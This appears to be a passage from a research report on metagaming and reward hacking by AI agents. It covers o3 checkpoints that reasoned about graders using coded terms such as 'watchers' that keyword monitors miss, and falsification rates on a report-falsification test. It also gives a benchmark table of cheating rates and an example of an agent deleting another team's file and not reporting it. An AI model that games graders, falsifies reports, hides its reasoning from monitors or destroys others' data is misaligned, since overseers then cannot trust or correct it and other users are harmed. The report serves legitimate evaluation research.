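Metagaming became more common during o3's training, in tests of both alignment and ability. It increased even where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. More metagaming didn't consistently make the model behave better, partly because a model can mispredict what a grader rewards.

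An agent's beliefs about a grader can also affect its behaviour when no such grader exists. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes agents that tried to defeat a check that they expected but that the real grader didn't perform.

A developer can search an agent's reasoning for metagaming, but a keyword search would miss some of it. Late o3 checkpoints used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review.

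A decline in metagaming is also ambiguous. In the report-falsification test, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, while the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI hadn't yet found a way to tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

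### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. For reward hacking, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

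| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

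Small differences between models may be noise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on the scenarios. Thaman found exploit rates of 0% to 13.9% among 13 older models on a different set of tasks.

These rates are measured on finished models, so they can't be used to tell which grader placements produced them. A low rate could come from better graders, later safety training, or environments with fewer shortcuts to learn from. The model might also recognise the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can use the published scores to choose between training methods.

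To compare two placements, a developer would have to train the same starting model with each, then run both versions on the same scenarios. If one version cheats in 4% of runs and the other in 8%, the developer would need about 280 independent runs of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The developer should also repeat the training several times with each placement, since chance can affect whether a model discovers an exploit.
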